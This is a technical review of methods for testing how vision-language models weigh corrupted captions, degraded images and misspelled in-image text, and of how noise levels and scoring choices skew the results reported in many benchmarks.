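The choice of which words to change matters as much as whether to replace or delete them. Testers can change words at random to measure how reliance on text declines as the text gets worse, or target specific words to test whether the model can get a particular fact from the image. Targeting colour words removes every colour from a set of captions by changing only about 3% of the words, while changing 20% of the words at random leaves about four-fifths of the colours in place.

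A targeted test needs a control that alters the same number of other words. If deleting "waits" changes the model's answers as much as deleting "blue", the word that gives the answer, the model is reacting to the damaged text and not to the loss of the answer.

### Why the noise level is not the amount of information removed

Suppose an answer-bearing word occurs *m* times in the text, and the tester replaces each word independently with probability *p*. The probability that every copy disappears is *p* to the power *m*:

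| Copies of the word | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.216 | 0.512 |

At a noise level of 0.2, a caption that mentions "blue" once loses the word 20% of the time. A passage that mentions it three times loses all three copies about as often (21.6%) only when the noise level reaches 0.6. If a benchmark mixes one-line captions with long reports, the same noise level removes the answer from many of the captions but hardly any of the reports. A model might then seem to rely on reports more than captions only because the reports still contain the answer.

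The probabilities change slightly if the tester alters an exact share of the words, as in the procedure above. If a ten-word caption contains three copies of the answer and the tester replaces six words, the chance of losing all three copies is 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8, or 16.7%. The difference is negligible in long texts.

The formula also counts only copies of a word. A caption without "blue" can still reveal the answer by comparing the bus to the sky. If the caption keeps "blue" but loses "bus", it is unclear what was blue. A model may also be able to guess a missing word from the remaining ones.

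The best solution is to measure how well the model can still get the text answer from the damaged text. At each noise level, the tester gives the model the question and the damaged text without the image, and reports text-only accuracy, the share of items where the model gives the text answer. A run with only the question gives the baseline, which is how often the model gives that answer from its language prior or by guessing.

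For example, suppose a model shown an image with an undamaged false caption gives the text answer on 50% of items, and this falls to 20% at a noise level of 40%. The meaning of this fall depends on the model's text-only accuracy. If that accuracy also fell, from 95% to 40%, then the model gave the text answer for about half of the captions it could use in both conditions (50 out of 95, and 20 out of 40), so its reliance on usable text hardly changed. If text-only accuracy stayed at 95%, the same fall would be good evidence that the damage made the model rely less on text that still gave the answer.

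### From one wrong noun to nonsense

Early tests changed as little as possible. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, replaced one noun per caption and asked models whether the caption was correct. They took several precautions to make sure that the new caption was false but plausible:

- The new noun came from the same category as the old one, for example "motorcycle" for "bicycle".
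- They replaced only nouns that appeared in more than one of the captions people had written for the image.
- The new noun could not be among the objects that annotators had labelled in the image.
- Of the possible false captions for an image, they kept the one that an image-captioning model found most likely.

In an early version of the text-only check, a model that saw only the captions scored 55.6%, where chance is 50%, so the wording alone did little to show which captions were correct. The best model with images scored 64.1%, but it accepted most captions, true or false. It recognised 91.9% of the correct captions and only 36.4% of the false ones. People scored 92.9% by majority vote.

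Even with these precautions, some replacements were harmless. All the annotators accepted a caption about a cat lying next to "an opened keyboard", where the original had "laptop". An automatic check against a list of objects can't catch this, because an open laptop does have a keyboard.

FOIL measures whether a model can detect an error when asked to look for one. A model could do this well and still repeat the error when the same caption accompanies an ordinary question.

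Later studies changed more words. In *UMIC*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2021) trained a model to rate captions by showing it good and damaged ones. For one type of damaged caption, they replaced 30% of the words, swapping only nouns, verbs and adjectives for others of the same part of speech. They chose 30% because captions written by models average about ten words, of which around three are keywords. Replacing those three can change nearly everything that describes the picture, while replacing three words at random would change only about one keyword on average.

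Matching the part of speech also keeps the sentence mostly grammatical. Lee and colleagues created ungrammatical captions separately by repeating or removing random words or changing the word order. Training on all these types of captions, together with captions from other images, raised the model's Kendall correlation with human ratings on their new dataset from 0.299 to 0.328. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the replaced words from that of the other types.

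The source of the substitutes can matter a lot. Park, Um and colleagues (2023), in *RoCOCO*, tested models that match images with captions. The model ranks a large pool of captions for each photograph, and the score is how often a correct caption comes first. Park and colleagues added 25,000 altered captions to the 25,000 originals, each with one noun replaced. These are the results for a version of BLIP, a widely used model at the time:

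| Substitute for a noun such as "umbrella" | Correct caption ranked first (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original captions only) | 81.9 |
| A word related to danger, such as "gun" | 67.8 |
| A word from the same category, such as "rope" | 59.3 |
| A word from another category, such as "pizza" | 57.3 |
| Any English word from a language model's vocabulary | 48.4 |

The random vocabulary did the most harm, although it produced the strangest captions. Park and colleagues suggest that models are vulnerable to word combinations that were rare in their training captions.

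Park and colleagues replaced the noun whose removal changed the models' internal representation of the caption the least, rather than a random one. When they deleted a noun without replacing it, BLIP scored 59.3% for the least influential noun, 65.5% for a random noun and 72.7% for the most influential one. Errors from deletion are probably less serious than errors from replacement, since a caption that lacks a noun may still be true of the picture.

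Replacing more words misled BLIP less. When Park and colleagues replaced two random words per caption, BLIP scored 73.6%, and this rose to 77.5% with three, 79.5% with four and 80.5% with five. In a matching test, the model chooses between the original caption and the damaged one, so heavy damage makes the damaged caption easier to reject. But in a question-answering test the damaged caption is often the only text the model has, so the same damage may leave it with nothing useful to follow.

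### Broken grammar as a warning

People who read a garbled sentence may also infer that something went wrong in transmission and rely on the sentence less. Barua and colleagues base their text noise on this idea, treating out-of-place words and broken syntax as evidence that a passage is unreliable.

Unlike garbled text, contradictory text shows no sign of being wrong. The error in "A green bus with no passengers waits at the stop" can be found only by looking at the image. A model could therefore ignore every garbled caption and still follow every fluent false one. Random noise tests how a model responds when text becomes visibly worse and loses information. Contradictory text tests whether the model checks a credible statement against the image, so a good result on one test is weak evidence about the other.

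*RoCOCO* can't show whether models treat broken grammar as a sign that a caption is unreliable, because a caption with five random words also describes the image less well. Shuffling the caption's words is a better control because it breaks the grammar but keeps every word, as in "stop blue the with at no bus passengers waits a". If a model still answers "blue" from the shuffled caption alone, but follows it less than the intact caption when it is also given the image, the broken grammar is probably the reason.

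Shuffling a caption can also remove information, particularly when the caption describes several objects and it is no longer clear which colour belongs to which object. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) measured how well the internal representations of vision models can be mapped onto those of language models reading captions of the same images. Scrambling the captions weakened this match more than reducing them to their nouns did. This suggests that word order carries quite a lot of information, although the measurement doesn't test the models' answers. Text-only accuracy therefore needs to be measured separately for shuffled captions.

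### Masked words in translation

Much of the evidence on masking comes from multimodal translation, in which a system translates a caption with the help of the image. Earlier work found that such systems translated about as well with unrelated images as with the right ones. Caglayan and colleagues suspected that the text alone was enough because the captions were so short and simple. To test this, they masked parts of the English captions and scored the French translations with METEOR, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale up to 100.

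With complete sentences, the systems with images scored at most 70.9 and the text-only system scored 70.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. Masking the colours made the difference clearer. On the 247 test sentences that contained a colour, the text-only system got 32.5% of the colours right, a simpler system that received only a summary of the whole image got 36.5%, and the systems that could attend to different parts of the image got 44.5%. In one example, the text-only system output "white" for the colour of a girl's towel, and the system with the image correctly output "blue".

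The gains were larger when Caglayan and colleagues masked the main noun in every mention of something visible, such as "lady" or "dress". This masked 26.2% of the words. Images then raised METEOR scores by up to 4.2 points for French, 2.7 for German and 1.7 for Czech. With mismatched images, the best French system lost 9.7 points and scored well below the text-only system, so it must have been using what the images showed.

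They also kept only the first few words of each sentence and masked the rest. The average sentence has 12 words, so keeping 20 leaves most sentences complete:

| Words kept | METEOR with the right image | Points lost with a mismatched image | Points lost by the text-only system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.3 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 42.2 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 64.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 70.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
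| All | 70.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The mismatched image lowered scores by 6.4 points with four words left and by 0.7 with the full sentence, so the systems relied on the image much more when they had little text. But with four words left, having no image lowered scores by only 3.7 points. The other 2.7 points were presumably lost because the wrong image misled the systems. The loss from a mismatched image therefore overstates how much the right image helps, though it is still a good sign that the system uses the image's content.

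Caglayan and colleagues masked the training sentences as well as the test sentences, so each system had learned from thousands of examples that the text would have gaps and that the image could help fill them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to use images when the text is insufficient, but it doesn't show that a vision-language model trained on intact text will use the image when someone adds noise to its caption.

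In *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021) examined why images sometimes seem to help even when the text is complete. They built translation systems with a gate, a set of learned numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much image information enters. After training on complete sentences, the average gate value was below one ten-billionth, so the systems had in effect learned to ignore the image.

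Their translations were still slightly better than those of a text-only system. Wu and colleagues attribute this to regularization, where the extra input acts as noise during training and keeps the system from fitting the training data too closely. When they replaced the image features with random numbers, the gains were about the same. Across 18 comparisons, the system did better with real images in ten and with random numbers in eight.

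They then masked the common content words, which make up around 45% of the text. The scores here are BLEU, another measure of similarity to a human translation:

| System | BLEU with real images | BLEU with random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 11.39 (no image input) | – |
| Gated system | 14.79 | 11.40 |
| Gated system that retrieves its own images | 16.67 | 12.08 |

The benefit now came almost entirely from the real images. Comparing real images with random numbers is a stronger test than comparing with a text-only system, because the image and random-number versions have the same structure and the same opportunity for regularization.

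The gate is a less reliable measure than the scores. With masked text, its average value in the simpler system was 0.047 for real images and 0.032 for random numbers. The system therefore let in a fair amount of useless input, so an open gate doesn't prove that the image is helping.

### Word noise with current models

The early translation systems were small and specialised, but some of the lessons apply to current models. *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?* (2026) reports that stronger image encoders can improve results on masked text, but that gains on the standard translation benchmarks may not mean the model is using the image.

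Training on damaged text also still changes how much a model uses images. Mąka, Andruszkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Visual Sensitivity of LLMs on Multimodal Machine Translation*, fine-tuned three general vision-language models on captions and their translations. In one version they deleted random words from the source sentences, and in another they masked words for colours, people and other nouns. They tuned the rate of damage between 10% and 30%. The test used complete but ambiguous sentences, each with an image that showed which of two translations was right. These are the results for English to German, where guessing would score 50%:

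| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | Intact text (%) | Random word deletion (%) | Targeted masking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 74.00 | 71.67 | 76.89 | 73.44 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 75.33 | 69.33 | 76.00 | 72.22 |
| IDEFICS 9B | 68.67 | 65.89 | 70.22 | 67.78 |

Fine-tuning on intact text made all three models worse at using the image, probably because the training sentences rarely required the image. Randomly deleting words from the text prevented this and raised the scores above their starting level, though only slightly for the 8B model. These improvements appeared on intact sentences, unlike Caglayan and colleagues' results.

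Targeted masking helped less than random deletion, even though it removed the words that are easiest to infer from images. One possible reason is that masking leaves a placeholder for each missing word. A model can learn to use the image only when a placeholder is present, and the test sentences have none. Random deletion leaves no placeholder, so any sentence might be missing words, which would encourage the model to use the image every time. Mąka and colleagues did not test this explanation.

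Among recent tests of finished models, Barua and colleagues' experiments with random word replacement come closest to the procedure above. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) instead inserts, deletes and replaces random characters, at five levels of severity, while keeping the image the same. It tests SmolVLM and LLaVA-OneVision. Character noise is closer to ordinary typing errors, but it makes the amount of lost information even harder to judge, because changing one character can leave a word readable, as in "bluee", or turn it into a different word, as when "no" becomes "so".

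*Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* corrupts the text of multiple-choice questions about images in 18 ways and tests models including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Janus-Pro. The word-level changes are abbreviations, synonyms, swapped words, repeated words and misspellings. Synonyms were among the most harmful, even though they remove very little information. In the paper's example, "the two blue lego figures" becomes "the two azure lego statues". Perhaps some substitutes were poor synonyms, or the models depend on familiar wording.

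This study corrupts the question rather than a caption, so a wrong answer may mean that the question no longer made clear what to find. A test of reliance on the context should leave the question and the answer options intact.

Heavy damage can also make a question impossible to answer. The researchers therefore tested people on items with both text and image damage, and people answered about 80% correctly. The researchers interpret this as a drop of roughly 20 points, which assumes that people would answer every undamaged item correctly. We need the human score on the undamaged items to tell how much of the shortfall the damage caused.

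## Degrading the image

Researchers can also degrade the image and leave the text intact. As with corrupted text, the nominal noise level is a poor measure of how much usable information is lost.

### What each operation removes

The simplest operation mixes the image with random noise, pixel by pixel:

new image = (1 − *a*) × image + *a* × noise

The noise level *a* ranges from 0, which leaves the image intact, to 1, which leaves only noise. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and a larger standard deviation σ spreads this average over a wider area. A tester can also black out part of the image or only the object in question, or use an image-editing model to replace that object with a different one.

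| Operation | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing with noise | Contrast and fine detail everywhere | Large shapes and rough colours |
| Gaussian blur | Detail smaller than the blur | Layout, large shapes and colours |
| Blacking out an area | Everything in that area | A sharp picture elsewhere |
| Masking the object | The object's own pixels | Its outline and surroundings |
| Replacing the object | The object and its outline | Surroundings that still suit the old object |

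Only replacing the object makes the original answer wrong. If a lorry now stands where the bus was, the answer to "Is there a bus?" is no. If a black rectangle covers the bus, there could still be a bus behind it, so "yes" isn't an unreasonable guess.

### Documents, street scenes and resizing

The same setting can make a document unreadable and leave a street scene recognizable, because noise averages out over large areas. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the noise is spread evenly over that range, and *a* = 0.75. The noise in a single pixel then has a standard deviation of about 55. If the side of the bus was 100 levels brighter than the road, the difference falls to 25, which is too small to make out from one pixel. But over an area of 100 by 100 pixels, the standard deviation of the average noise is only about 0.55, so the bus still stands out.

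A small printed "c" may differ from an "e" in only four pixels. The degradation reduces the difference between black and white from 255 to 64, and averaging over the four pixels only halves the noise, to about 28. Even an ideal reader would therefore confuse the two letters about one time in eight, which is enough to ruin a page of small print.

Blur also harms small details more than large ones. It multiplies the contrast of a striped pattern by exp(−2π²σ²/*d*²), where *d* is the distance between neighboring stripes. With σ = 4 pixels, bus windows 80 pixels apart keep 95% of their contrast, but pen strokes 8 pixels apart keep less than 1%. The effect of blacking out part of an image depends mostly on which part is covered. The top half of a street photograph may be mostly sky, while the top half of an invoice probably has the company's name on it.

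Many models resize an image before encoding it, which changes the strength of any blur or noise a tester has added. Gemma 3, for example, resizes images to 896 by 896 pixels. If a tester blurs a photograph 3,584 pixels wide with σ = 4, shrinking it to 896 pixels leaves a blur of only σ = 1. Shrinking also averages noise over blocks of 16 pixels, which cuts its standard deviation to about a quarter. If the photograph is only 448 pixels wide, the model enlarges it and the same blur grows to σ = 8. The same setting can therefore produce very different amounts of degradation in two images from one dataset, or in one image given to two models.

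Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, applied motion blur of 5 to 15 pixels and resized the inputs for eight captioning models. Heavy motion blur and heavy JPEG compression did the most damage, while mild blur and speckle noise did little. This ranking is hard to generalise because there is no common scale for comparing 15 pixels of motion blur with a given amount of compression.

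It is safer to damage the image after resizing it to the encoder's input size, and to save the result so that people can check what is still readable. At each noise level, the tester should also report accuracy with the damaged image and no context. This image-only accuracy is the counterpart of text-only accuracy for damaged captions.

A model that answers correctly when the image is blurred may not be using the image. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) increased Gaussian blur step by step on twelve benchmarks and measured how often answers stayed the same and how often they were correct. In one example, a model read different numbers from the image as the blur increased, but each time it said their difference was the same, correct value.

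### Removing most of the image, or only the object

*Seeing without Looking* probably has the most complete set of image tests. It covers seven open models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen3-VL (4B, 8B and 32B), Gemma-3-12B, InternVL3-8B and Molmo-7B. Most experiments use 300 questions from POPE, which ask whether a named object is in a photograph. The others use A-OKVQA (questions that need some general knowledge), MME (a broad set of perception and reasoning questions) and AMBER (open-ended descriptions).

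The researchers first deleted random image tokens just before they reached the language model. With 75% of the tokens gone, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3 points on POPE. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B didn't decline steadily, and scored slightly higher with 25% of the tokens missing than with none missing, though with 300 questions this could easily be chance. Deleting a token doesn't necessarily remove that part of the picture, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches and the remaining tokens may still carry some of what the deleted ones showed.

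The researchers therefore damaged the pixels as well. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy was:

| Condition | POPE (%) | A-OKVQA (%) | MME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact image | 96 | 85 | 85 |
| Top half black | 87 | 75 | 78 |
| Three quarters black | 78 | 68 | 73 |
| Noise, *a* = 0.5 | 89 | 74 | 79 |
| Noise, *a* = 0.75 | 67 | 68 | 76 |
| All black ("no image") | 51 | 46 | 53 |

The researchers label the noise condition "blur" in their tables, but it is the noise mixture described above. They applied it before each model resized the image, so the effective amount of noise may differ between models. This might be why Gemma-3-12B fell to 78% on POPE at *a* = 0.5 while the other models stayed between 89% and 93%, though the researchers didn't test this.

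The researchers conclude from these modest drops that benchmark accuracy overstates how much models depend on fine visual detail. But POPE's format also makes the drops look smaller. The object is absent in about half of the questions, and damage that hides things mostly pushes a model towards "no", the correct answer to those questions. Qwen3-VL-8B scored about 70% overall under the stronger noise. It answered 93% of questions about absent objects correctly, but only 46% of those about present objects, a large drop from 95% with intact images.

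With an all-black image, the extreme case, six of the seven models almost never said "yes", which gives about 50% on POPE without any guessing. "No" is a fair answer about a black picture, so this control differs from a mismatched image. The 46% score on A-OKVQA is well above the 25% expected from guessing among the four options it normally offers, so models could evidently answer some questions from the text.

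Next, the researchers damaged only the object in question, using items where the correct answer was "yes". GPT-5 picked out the object's name, two vision models located and outlined it, and Gemini 3 painted in a replacement. After checks by hand, 117 POPE items remained for the replacement test. This is how often each model still said the object was present:

| Model | Intact (%) | Object masked (%) | Box around object black (%) | Object replaced (%) |
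|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Molmo-7B | 94 | 67 | 46 | – |

The masking results are weaker evidence than they seem that the models ignore the image, because a black shape with the outline of a baseball glove is still recognizable as one. Covering the whole box around the object removes the outline, and the models then answered "yes" less often.

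A "yes" is harder to excuse when the object has been replaced, because the correct answer is now "no", yet the models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of "yes" answers fell from 84% with a black box to 34% with a replacement. It seems to have treated a visible new object as better evidence that the old one was gone, which is sensible.

A model can lose most of its preference for "yes", measured in log-odds, and still give that answer. The preference averaged 4.56 on intact images, or odds of about 96 to 1. Masking the object lowered it to 2.20 (9 to 1), and the black box and the replacement each lowered it to about 1.1 (3 to 1). With the all-black image it was −0.14, or nearly even odds.

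The researchers leave three explanations open for why accuracy holds up so well:

- **Redundancy:** a few image tokens may carry most of what the model needs.
- **Coarse cues:** the general type of scene may be enough to answer the question.
- **Language priors:** the model may get the answer from regularities in language.

Redundancy among the image tokens could explain the token-dropping result. The researchers also found that tokens from different parts of the image became more alike in the encoder's deeper layers, so a random quarter of them might represent the whole picture fairly well. But redundancy can't explain the "yes" answers after a replacement, because no part of the new image shows the old object.

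A prior based on the question alone doesn't explain the results well either, since the "yes" answers nearly disappeared with the all-black image (although a black image may push models towards "no"). Coarse visual cues seem a more likely explanation. A player on a baseball field makes a glove likely, and the field is still there after the glove is gone. The model must have learned in training that gloves and baseball fields go together, so this explanation combines a visual cue with a learned expectation.

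### When the surroundings supply the answer

*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2025) tests the role of the surroundings more directly. The researchers took photographs with a clear target object, such as a laptop in an office, and used an image model to replace it with objects that fit the scene well, moderately or poorly. One poor fit was a large piece of ham on the desk. Six models had to name the object in a given region. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the object, to everything around it or to the whole image, at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0.

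Without noise, the models correctly named about 80% of the original objects but only about 40% of objects that fit the scene poorly. With noise of 0.5 on the object, accuracy fell to about 50% for the originals and almost to zero for replacements from other categories. As noise on the surroundings increased, the models got steadily better at naming poorly fitting objects. The surroundings therefore help a model name an obscured object that belongs in the scene, but make poorly fitting objects harder to name.

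This makes it hard to interpret accuracy on a damaged object in its usual setting. If a model correctly outputs "laptop" when the laptop is mostly noise, its answer may be based on the desk. To test whether the model can still recognize the object, a tester should use objects that are out of place, because answers based on the scene will then usually be wrong.

The edited images may contain artefacts that help the models. For instance, accuracy was slightly higher for a laptop newly painted into the image than for the original one. Merlo and colleagues therefore repeated part of the analysis with one small model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, on unedited photographs of ordinary and out-of-place objects, and found broadly similar patterns. The model paid less attention to the target in these photographs, and they suggest this might be partly because they had shrunk the photographs from 1,920 pixels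 wide to 640.

### Admitting that the image is unreadable

When an image is badly damaged, the best answer is often that the question can't be answered. *Seeing without Looking* tested whether models give this answer by adding an "unknown" option to the POPE questions. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it in 81% of cases under noise of *a* = 0.75, but in only 5% with three quarters of the image black and never with an all-black image. Gemma-3-12B was similar, at 78%, 9% and 0%. Molmo-7B chose it in 16% of cases under noise, and the other four models in at most 3%.

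Among models that often used the option to express uncertainty, whether they did so depended largely on the type of corruption. One possible reason is that noise makes the whole picture look defective, while blacking out an area leaves the rest sharp. An all-black image may look like a picture with nothing in it. A test with only one type of corruption could make the same model seem very cautious or very overconfident, depending on the type.

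Allowing "unknown" as an answer also changes the accuracy score. Under the stronger noise, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 60% when it had to say yes or no and 15% when it could also say "unknown", because "unknown" counted as wrong. When it had that option and still chose yes or no, it was right about four times in five. The results should therefore list "unknown" answers in a separate column.

In free descriptions of AMBER images, the effect of degrading the image varied by model. Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned at least one unsupported object in 32.8% of its descriptions of intact images, 26.7% under the stronger noise and 45.7% with the top half black. It also mentioned slightly fewer of the real objects under noise, so it may have become more cautious. Gemma-3-12B's rate of descriptions with unsupported objects rose under noise, from 26.7% to 33.6%.

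Damage to a single detail is harder to notice than damage to the whole image. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) introduced SciFigBench, a benchmark of 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from scientific papers. Two versions of the test blur one element per figure. In one, nothing else in the figure reveals what the element was, so the model should say that it can't read it. In the other, the model can work out the answer, for example from the scale of an axis.

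In one chart, the researchers blurred the label "Academic Funding" and asked about the blurred region. GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that wasn't in the chart. These are the results for five of the eight models:

| Model | Description quality, intact figure (0–100) | Admits it can't read an unrecoverable element (%) | Correct share of answers about recoverable elements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
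| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 8 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 71 | 66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 | 19 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 15 | 29 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 5 | 15 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro describe intact figures about equally well, but GPT-5.2 admitted the problem in 8% of the unrecoverable cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 71%, so description quality doesn't predict this gap. GPT-5.2 also made up an answer in 96% of these cases. Since its two rates add up to more than 100%, it must sometimes have admitted the problem and then answered anyway.

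How often a model reports the problem also depends on the form of the question. When GPT-5.2 was asked only to describe the figure, it mentioned the unreadable element 23% of the time. Oamen and colleagues suggest that a direct question leads a model to give a definite answer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the problem more often when asked directly (71%) than when describing the figure (59%).

Noise over the whole figure barely affected GPT-5.2's descriptions, which scored 91.3, but blurring one unrecoverable element lowered the score to 81.7. A model whose score drops only slightly under general noise may therefore still do poorly when one important label is missing.

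The benchmark also includes false captions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both followed the figure rather than the caption on 89% of the false claims, while Phi-4 Multimodal repeated 95% of them. Although GPT-5.2 matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on this test, it is much more likely than Gemini to invent text it can't read.

### Corrupted images in hallucination benchmarks

Hallucination benchmarks use similar operations to test whether poor images make models invent things. An early example is *Hallu-PI* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which has 1,260 altered images and tests 12 models of that period. It covers noise, blur, weather effects, cropping, digital distortions such as pixelation, and grids that combine four pictures, along with misleading prompts.

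Noise and blur had fairly little effect. On pairs of yes-or-no questions where both answers had to be right, GPT-4V scored 47.3% on the original images, 42.3% with noise and 41.8% with blur. Digital distortions lowered the score to 34.0%. The grids had a larger effect, cutting GPT-4V's combined score for descriptions and yes-or-no questions from 42.0 to 18.0. But grids pose a different kind of difficulty, because the model has to find the right picture before it can answer, and if it resizes the grid to a fixed size, each picture gets only a quarter of the pixels.

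Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHALE*, generated over 30,000 pairs of images and instructions, and tested 21 models under clean and noisy conditions. These are the average accuracies on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions:

| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean | 84.9 |
| Image corruption (salt-and-pepper noise, blur or JPEG compression) | 84.5 |
| Adversarial noise, designed to mislead an image encoder | 81.6 |
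| Distracting text inserted in the image | 60.0 |
| Misleading sentence before the question | 51.0 |

Ordinary image corruption lowered scores by less than half a point, while one misleading sentence lowered them by 34. The two corruptions weren't equally severe, so this gap doesn't show that models handle bad images better than bad text. The images came from short prompts such as "A toy bear in brown in front of a television". A large brown bear is still easy to recognise after moderate blur, whereas the misleading sentence directly supports a wrong answer.

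Yan and colleagues also report a resistance rate, the share of items answered correctly under clean conditions that stay correct after the change. This excludes items the model couldn't answer to begin with. But it has a similar weakness to normalized accuracy, because a model that always answers "yes" would have a resistance rate of 100% on yes-or-no questions.

Errors can also persist after the image quality improves. In *DIQ-H*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on over 500 video sequences with motion blur, sensor noise, compression and other defects. In some sequences, only the early frames are bad. A model might mistake a red car for a blue truck in a blurred frame and keep calling it a blue truck when the picture is clear. The share of such errors that a model eventually corrected (the recovery rate) was 78.5% for GPT-4o, 75.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 38.9% for Phi-3-Vision.

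These rates don't give a fair ranking, because the benchmark adjusts the damage based on each model's performance. It sets the strength of the damage by adding a weighted accuracy score and a weighted hallucination rate from the previous frame, so two models can receive quite different videos. Using the same damaged frames for every model would make the comparison fairer.

It's also unclear why the error persists. The questions form a conversation, so if the model's earlier answers stay in its input, "blue truck" becomes false text that conflicts with a clear image, much as a false caption would. A tester could find out whether the text or the blurred frame is responsible by deleting the earlier answer, keeping all the frames and asking again.

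## Corrupting words that appear inside the image

A tester can also keep the picture sharp and misspell the words in it, for example on a street sign or a scanned page. The model's task is usually to copy out the text, so the faithful answer includes the mistake. If a sign says "BAKREY", a model that answers "BAKREY" has read the sign, while a model that answers "BAKERY" has probably relied on the usual spelling. This scoring is the reverse of that in a corrupted-caption test, where a model that repeats a caption's error, such as calling a red bus blue, has relied on the caption instead of the image.

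Transcription faithfulness means copying text exactly as it appears, and silent correction means replacing an error with the expected word without saying so. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) changed a sign from "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL", and models still answered "MOTEL".

### Scoring a misspelled sign

Suppose the "BAKREY" sign hangs above a window full of bread, its letters are large and clear, and the prompt asks for the exact text. Three possible answers would score as follows:

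| Answer | Category | Word correct? | Character errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAKREY | Literal | Yes | 0 |
| BAKERY | Corrected | No | 2 |
| BREWERY | Invented | No | 4 |

Character errors are the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the answer into the printed word. Neither this count nor word accuracy shows whether the model has corrected the printed word back to the original. Word accuracy marks "BAKERY" and "BREWERY" as equally wrong. The character error count is higher for "BAKERY" than for a misreading such as "BAKPEY", which has one error, but it doesn't show where the mistake came from. The tester therefore has to record both the printed word and the original word, and count how many answers match each.

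Counting corrections can still miss some reliance on language. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) gives two examples from DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads documents. The model read "ayreadl", a scrambled "already", as "already", which is a correction. But it read "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected", which is neither the printed word nor the original. This doesn't count as a correction, even though the model evidently relied more on English vocabulary than on the letters on the page.

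### Pages with altered words

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,455 pages of web text: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. They altered some of the words, typeset the result in a 9-point serif font, and gave it to the models as a page image. The correct answer is the altered text, since that is exactly what the page shows.

In English, they altered only words of at least four letters. They scrambled the inner letters ("standard" became "sdanartd"), swapped letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord") or replaced every letter at random ("xkpmewqi"). They applied one method to each version of a page, changing about 5% of the characters. An altered word usually had several changed letters, so only 25 to 46 of the roughly 600 words on an English page were affected.

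The 15 systems included eight general vision-language models, five that specialise in optical character recognition (OCR), and two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and docTR. The prompt for the general models asked for all the text and didn't mention errors. Lee and colleagues mainly report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words on the page. Scrambling raised this rate by less than 0.2 points for the traditional programs, by 0.6 to 3.4 points for the specialised models and by up to 6.9 points for the general ones. Gemini-3-Flash was an exception among the general models, with a rise of only 0.13 points.

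These increases are not a count of silent corrections. The following figures for scrambled English pages separate the two:

| System | Altered words wrong (%) | Share of those errors that restore the original word (%) | Altered words silently corrected (%) | Unaltered words wrong (%) | Words wrong on the original page (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
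| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37 | 24.0 | about 0.8 | 2.45 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95 | 31.3 | about 1.2 | 2.93 | 0.40 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81 | 58.6 | about 2.8 | 3.76 | 0.42 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40 | 46.4 | about 4.8 | 7.89 | 1.34 |

The model olmOCR-2-7B copied about 95% of the altered words exactly and silently corrected about 3%. The silent correction rate here is the error rate on altered words multiplied by the share of those errors that restore the original word. Lee and colleagues describe that share as if it applied to all the altered words, which would mean that the model corrected more than half of them.

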